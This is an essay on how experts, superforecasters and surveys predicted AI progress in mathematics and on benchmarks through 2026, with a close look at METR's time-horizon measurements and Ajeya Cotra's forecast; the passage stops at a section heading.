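Tao also told Patel that a fully autonomous attempt was not the right approach to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He could imagine "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools" solving such a problem. He believed that teams of humans and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", and that replacing mathematicians would require further breakthroughs. But he allowed that an AI might get lucky and solve a prestigious problem through a shortcut everyone else had missed, and that the next big advance in models might solve a few more of the Erdős problems.

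In 2023, Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics if people used it correctly. He and Patel both thought this prediction had held up well.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, also made a good prediction. In 2023 Patel asked him whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson said that winning gold would be just another benchmark. He knew that the problems required less creativity than outsiders supposed. In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), he explained to Patel that students can train for much of the contest, and that its geometry problems in particular can be solved by brute force.

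Sanderson described three ways AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. It might find a connection between two existing fields, which suits a system that knows every field. It might build a large new theory, as mathematicians had to do for Fermat's Last Theorem. Or it might work harder and produce a chain of reasoning thousands of pages long from which nobody learns much. He thought building the right new theory would take a different kind of skill from those AI had shown. He expected connections between fields to be the main source of useful progress over the next five years, with people still needed to judge which ones mattered.

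### The results of May to November 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured a limit on how fast that number could grow with *n*, and the model constructed arrangements that exceeded it. The Decoder reported that the solution used tools from a distant field, and that Gowers would have accepted it for a leading journal "without any hesitation". Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, was less surprised once he learned that it was a disproof, which requires only a counterexample rather than an argument covering every case.

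The result was still an important exception to what Tao had said in March, because many mathematicians had worked on this problem. At a panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that within a week humans had used its ideas to settle a different problem. But he put AI's success rate on a large batch of problems at perhaps 1%.

In August an employee at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove it, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) it raised the share of those zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that this took about 60 copies of the model working together for a day and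 a half. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. That was a fair statement about the mathematics, since a better partial bound needn't lead to a full proof, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict what AI would soon do.

On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. It can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The agents'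 combined working time was about a century.

The agents built on work by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to build singularities out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers. When they combined the layers, the external force stopped being smooth, so their results did not meet the problem's requirements, an obstacle that AI later overcame. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours about similar work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from that work.

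In October one of OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can't stay very intensely focused for long. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* explains that humans had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key step was an auxiliary equation that the model constructed.

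Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that he had worked with Claude to produce 17 million lines of Lean, and that two independent groups confirmed the result the next day. OpenAI had proved a weaker version in October, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. Keating called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

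### What the mathematicians got wrong

Most of what they said about the systems of early 2026 was true. Their descriptions just went out of date very quickly.

| Description of AI in 2026 | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| It has not really helped with much-studied Erdős problems (Tao, March 4) | Unit distance conjecture disproved, May 20 | 11 weeks |
| Its proofs are at most three or four pages long (Nature) | Navier–Stokes proof of 166 pages, September 8 | Under nine months |
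| It fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic, August 10) | Riemann hypothesis proved, November 20 | 15 weeks |

Many of the speakers said "yet", "to date" or "at the moment". A reader who dropped those words turned a correct description into a wrong forecast. Luong's remark about hundred-page proofs was more useful than most because he gave both the current level and some evidence that it was rising.

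Tao was right that the next big advance in AI would lead to more solved problems, but he expected only a few. Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. Tao had also said that AI was weak at the part of a problem that resists known methods. The Navier–Stokes proof is a clear case of AI dealing with such a part. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had supplied most of the strategy, and AI found the missing piece. By September, Axios reported, Tao was predicting that mathematics would leave its "era of proof scarcity".

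His belief in teams of humans and AI is harder to score. The Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with Claude, which fits his description of smart humans with extremely powerful tools. Mathematicians also directed the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But the human share of the work seems to have been smaller than he had in mind. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and OpenAI presented the proof of local smoothing as the work of its model. Because "a lot longer" has no date, the forecast could still turn out to be right, and it is hard to say what would refute it.

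Many mathematicians had reasoned that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require a new theory, and that AI couldn't build theories. AI contributed most of a proof in 2026, so at least one of these premises is doubtful, but nobody yet knows which. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work, which might mean that Claude had developed new ideas. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

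Claude's explanation of the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to publish it because he considered it unreadable. One would expect that length if AI had simply worked harder, the last of Sanderson's three possibilities, but a long proof can also contain a new theory. If mathematicians find a new theory in it, they will have been wrong about AI, but if they find that existing techniques were enough, they will have been wrong about the problem and may have been right about AI.

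A mathematician who tried a public chatbot in the summer was also examining a different system from the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026) that the model behind the proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". No outsider had tested that model, and few could have paid for the computing time. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), puts it at about $15 million or more.

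### A record that stopped rising

The search for elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions it has among the fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies of Harvard found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the record within days.

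Lewis Combes of the University of Sydney, who was also searching for such curves, then half-expected a new record every week. He thought the two announcements might be advertising an unpublished method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. But by mid-November the record had risen by only one more, to 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on AI and mathematics. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, estimated that he and others had searched about 10 billion billion curves. They had found three of rank at least 32.

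All the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular kind of surface. Li found several more surfaces that work. But Combes saw no sign that any person or computer knew how to reach arbitrarily high ranks, and his colleague Blair Butler thought that progress on whether ranks have a limit would take a new idea.

Combes's inference from two quick successes was reasonable but wrong. The early gains came from applying much more computing power and effort to an old method, and were not evidence of how far that method would go. Mathematicians in the same field made the opposite mistake that autumn by expecting too little.

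Quanta presented the search as showing AI's "current limits". The slowdown might reflect a weakness of present models, but it might also come from the mathematics. If no curve of rank 33 exists, or if such curves are too rare for this kind of search to find, a better model would not find one this way either, though it might prove that rank has a limit.

Theory-building may be another weakness. In the summer Noam Brown of OpenAI said that mathematics was still unsolved and that Astra, the company's best public model, was not building new branches of it, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what it is. The autumn's proofs do not establish whether AI can decide which concepts are worth having, and Patel and Sanderson pointed out that people can take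 a century to recognise a good one. Group theory, the study of symmetry, took decades to be accepted after Évariste Galois's work. A forecast that AI will be slow to build theories could therefore look correct for years because nobody had recognised the theories it had built.

### Why famous mistakes are a poor sample

Writers on AI keep retelling the stories of Lee Sedol and Hinton because confident experts turned out to be wrong. Boston Review describes an argument, popular among mathematicians, that begins with people saying AI could never master Go. Hardly anyone tells stories about the experts who said in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2026, or about the players who correctly judged that a chess program was weak and unlikely to improve much within a year.

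Selective retelling can make experts seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose 1,000 specialists make forecasts and 100 are wrong. If people retell half of the wrong forecasts but only 5% of the right ones, the stories in circulation will include 50 mistakes and 45 successes. Someone who learns about experts from these stories will conclude that they are wrong more than half the time, when the true figure is 10%. The selection can also favour one direction of error. People look for experts who expected too little after a year of AI breakthroughs, and for overly optimistic forecasts, such as Simon's prediction about chess, after a disappointing decade.

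Good forecasts about change are easy to overlook too. Skuse's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that in 2022 Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, chose to devote a symposium held in his honour to how technology would affect mathematics. The choice showed good judgement, but Venkatesh wasn't making a specific claim that could later come strikingly true.

News of AI's successes is hard to interpret when the failures go unreported. Suppose a company tries a model on 200 open problems, solves four and announces only those. The public doesn't hear about the 196 failures. If the next announcement contains eight solutions, the model may have become twice as good, or the company may have tried twice as many problems. The mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, avoided this by reporting every attempt. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math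 Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known result in 23 of 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining 8. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory panel set up by OpenAI has recommended that companies publish how they chose their problems.

To sample specialists' forecasts fairly, researchers would choose the forecasters before anyone knows the outcome, for example by including everyone who marks proofs for First Proof in a given year. Each specialist would record which model they had examined, with what tools and budget, and give probabilities for specific claims with dates, such as "no AI will prove this conjecture by the end of 2027". Vague claims such as "humans will still matter" would not count. The researchers would then score all the forecasts, including unremarkable ones and those from people who later lost interest,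 and compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue.

The sample would also have to cover many years and several fields. Two companies using similar methods produced the Navier–Stokes, local smoothing and Riemann results within eleven weeks of one another, so a mathematician who failed to foresee all three made something closer to one mistake than three. Forecasts from periods of slow progress would be just as valuable, because a specialist who always expects rapid progress will seem accurate in 2026 but would have been wrong for most of the 1970s.

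Some current forecasts could be added to such a sample. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in important fields, according to Axios. Aaronson admits that he was wrong about AI for years, and now doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. He scorns people who name an achievement that would change their minds and then name another once AI manages it. To score either forecast fairly, someone would have to define now what counts as a once-in-a-generation scientist, or as a theorem that people needed Aaronson to prove.

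## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

A few research groups ask all their forecasters the same dated questions before the outcomes are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. They answered 172 questions, some about the scores AI would reach on particular tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the first 38 known outcomes.

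Both groups expected too little of AI. The table shows how much probability each had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

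The experts gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the experts did worse on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

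In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, correctly for AI but incorrectly for hydrogen and carbon capture. Experts may expect fast progress because they know something superforecasters don't, or because people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it. The AI results alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Members of the educated public did far worse than either group. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

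### LEAP and the FrontierMath forecasts

Since mid-2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends out five or six questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered the second survey, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, so fewer than half were computer scientists or people from industry (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). But the subgroups' forecasts rarely differed much.

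One question in the first survey asked for the best score any model would reach on the original three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems.

| Best FrontierMath score | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median forecast | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public's median forecast | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Actual | about 41% | 94% by September 2026 | – |

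Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The typical expert had given only a 25% chance that the score would be above 93% by the end of 2030, but it passed that mark more than four years before then.

The experts' forecast for 2025 was too low largely because it started from an outdated score. The survey showed participants a best score of 19%, which dated from April, but in August a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29%. The experts expected the log-odds of the best score to rise by 0.65 between April and the end of the year. If they had applied the same pace to the August score, they would have forecast about 37%, which would have removed more than half of their ten-point error.

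The forecasts for later years were wrong mostly because the experts underestimated how fast the log-odds would rise. Their medians imply a rise of 0.5 a year in 2026 and 2027, and 0.3 a year after that. The log-odds actually rose by more than 3 in the first nine months of 2026.

Participants also wrote down their reasons. Some who gave low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over. One mathematician inferred a permanent limit from how language models worked, calling them "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and arguing that advanced mathematics needs a creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. A more optimistic participant reasoned from the trend, pointing out that scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months and that benchmark scores usually rise faster as they approach 50%. The argument from the trend was much closer to what happened.

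Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He says that he was more optimistic than most and that he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, whereas models had reached 94% by September. These statements are hard to reconcile, because 32% would have been a pessimistic answer for 2026. The first survey also had no question about that year, so the figure may have been his forecast for the end of 2025. In that case, he was off by about eight points rather than 62.

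Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't fully allowed for how fast low percentages rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

### Outdated views of the present

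An error about current AI capabilities carries over into every forecast that starts from it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the most worrying example, a 2025 study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if language models reached various abilities.

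*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models had several abilities. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts expected models to reach that level in the future, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test. Individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

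Experts who answered 0.3% on the assumption that models were still well behind virologists were therefore describing a situation that no longer existed. They should not necessarily have answered 1.5%, since that figure assumed other abilities too. They might also have decided, on learning that models had passed the test some time ago, that passing it was less dangerous than they had thought. But showing them the current score first would at least have prompted them to reconsider.

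The forecasters also tried to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Specialists had underestimated how well models would do on a written test, but they seem to have overestimated how much the same generation of models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

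A question about AI at work shows how forecasters can overestimate growth and still give too low a forecast when their starting figure is too low. LEAP told participants that generative AI was assisting 2% of American working hours in 2024. Most expected about 4% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Economists later revised the 2024 estimate to about 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40%, while most participants had expected it to double.

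### When AI would solve a famous problem

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. More than 1,000 researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in the month the results came out.

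The median was 28 years too late, but the size of that error doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be. A median of 2054 means a 50% chance by that year. One person with that median might have given a 15% chance by 2027 and another a 1% chance, and the result is much stronger evidence against the 1% forecast.

LEAP's participants were more optimistic nine months later. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a quarter gave at least 81%. LEAP's easier condition, which counted substantial help, may explain part of the difference from the AI Impacts survey. Todd, who was generally ahead of the panel, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known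 answers and having new insights.

He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who expected this. In July 2025, Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

LEAP's official result could still favour the pessimists. The answer is "No" without a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, and Todd notes that formal validation may take several years. If validation comes after 2027, forecasters who gave a low probability for 2027 will score well even though their prediction about AI was wrong in substance.

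### How wording changes the answer

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Their combined answers to one question gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. Their answers to another gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job.

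Respondents may think of nurses and plumbers when asked about "occupations" and of desk work when asked about "tasks". Whatever the reason, at least one of the answers is not a carefully considered forecast, so anyone quoting either date should include the question that produced it.

The change between surveys is more informative, because AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023. The predicted date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The respondents were not quite comparable, because the 2023 survey drew researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but both versions of the question show researchers expecting faster progress.

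A single survey question can produce several headline dates, depending on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If three researchers give a milestone a 90%, a 20% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%. Choosing between them could easily move the headline date by a decade or more.

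LEAP had a different problem with a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into weeks or months. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match.

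A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. More generally, the answer depends on how much the forecaster expects the panel to disagree. If the forecaster expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% when it isn't, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 21% that progress will be rapid. With 60% and 20%, the same answer corresponds to 7.5%. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the criticism and reworded both the report and its announcement. The problem doesn't affect the FrontierMath forecasts, which participants gave directly as scores.

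### Forecasts that were about right or too high

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior, with some experience in AI and a strong belief that it would advance quickly. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Actual |
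|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

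These forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath, although they answered months before LEAP's experts, whose forecasts were ten points too low. They had a better starting figure, since OpenAI had just announced a score of about 24% for o3. Some of them expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores that might alarm people. Their forecasts for software repairs were too high. Some reasoned that scores usually rise quickly to a benchmark's limit once they start rising, but this time the scores stopped short of it.

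Revenue was the largest underestimate, and others also found it hard to predict the following year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that it hasn't had one. LEAP's longer forecasts can't be checked yet. The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expect a loss of more than 4%. Forecasts of employment, like those of GDP, can be right even if the forecasters underestimate what AI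 can do.

Company leaders are the hardest group to score because nobody asked them the same questions. Todd thinks they were the main group to expect too much, but only slightly. In his view, someone would have done well by assuming that anything leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That judgement relies on public statements that people remember, and leaders make many vague ones. Leaders may know about unreleased models, but they also have investors to impress. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those years are still to come.

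Detailed scenarios that seemed extreme have also held up fairly well. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research and then advance explosively. Actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But it underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### How much the resolved questions show

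The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament can be compared by dividing the probabilities they gave to each of four AI results. The experts gave 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters to the MATH result, 3.5 times as much to MMLU, 2.2 times as much to QuALITY and 3.7 times as much to Olympiad gold. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

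But all the results came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is only about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower end. The LEAP results also share a cause, since a few months of unusually fast progress in mathematics decided both the FrontierMath result and the outcome of the Millennium forecasts.

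All of these outcomes also come from a few years in which AI advanced quickly. Superforecasters often start from how rarely large changes happen, and in a slow period this would probably have made their forecasts more accurate than the experts'. The tournament's climate questions are a small example.

A forecaster's accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence for their long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether reaching those scores would bring AI much closer to doing everything people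 do.

The groups' positions have also shifted. In a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. Superforecasters gave an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts gave the same odds for 2030 and the public for 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact by about twice as much as experts had.

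Both groups were again working from an old measurement. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that AISI had already tested in April. The measured horizon had doubled in under three weeks, though mainly because METR had tested a better model. The experts' forecasts of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030 imply little more than one doubling in up to four years.

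## Repeated measurement over successive models

The forecasters in LEAP's spring 2026 survey were predicting time horizons, which METR had already measured for more than 30 models. METR's graph of them begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and The New York Times has compared it to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Unlike the number of transistors, which engineers can count, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). How much we can infer from the graph about future models therefore depends on how METR produces each point.

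### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes about three seconds. A much longer one, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, so successes in one hour and four hours would make it a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of the few tasks that had no usable timings.

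Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For example, a model with a horizon of five hours and a *β* of 0.86 would have a 95% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 80% for a one-hour task and 23% for a 20-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

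The five hours in a five-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, as is often assumed. Models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do. A model's chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

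The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When METR gave outside contractors a few real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a five-hour task for a newcomer would take an experienced maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the best models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Over those years the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly 12 doublings.

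The slope of the trend line is more certain than any one model's horizon. If METR chose unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon would come out too short by a similar factor, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on the seven-month doubling time would be only about two years too early.

With a doubling time of *d* months, the line extends like this:

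horizon after *m* months = horizon now × 2^(*m*/*d*)

The table starts from a horizon of five hours, roughly the record at the end of 2025.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time to reach a month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | 35 months |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 20 months |
| 3 months | 80 hours | 1,280 hours | 15 months |

The doubling time therefore matters a great deal, and METR's estimate of it has changed. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, removed or rewrote flawed tasks, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 models (METR, 2026).

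| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their earlier scores. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. If it overestimated how long people would need for the other 26, recent progress would look faster than it was.

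Equal steps on the graph may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models of GPT-4's generation. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the graph may be a good record of ability on METR's tasks even where the hours are misleading.

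### Cotra's forecast

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how long the longest 50% horizon of any model would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, which corresponds to a doubling about every five months. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, a range that covers nearly everything between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time.

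By late February, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. For Cotra's original median to be right, the next doubling would have to take ten months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take three doublings in ten months, slightly slower than the pace METR had measured since 2024.

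The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is the same as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval alone doesn't rule out that there was no progress. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more certain than it would seem from their separate intervals. Cotra also relied on the raw results. The test had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

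### Why saturation widens the interval

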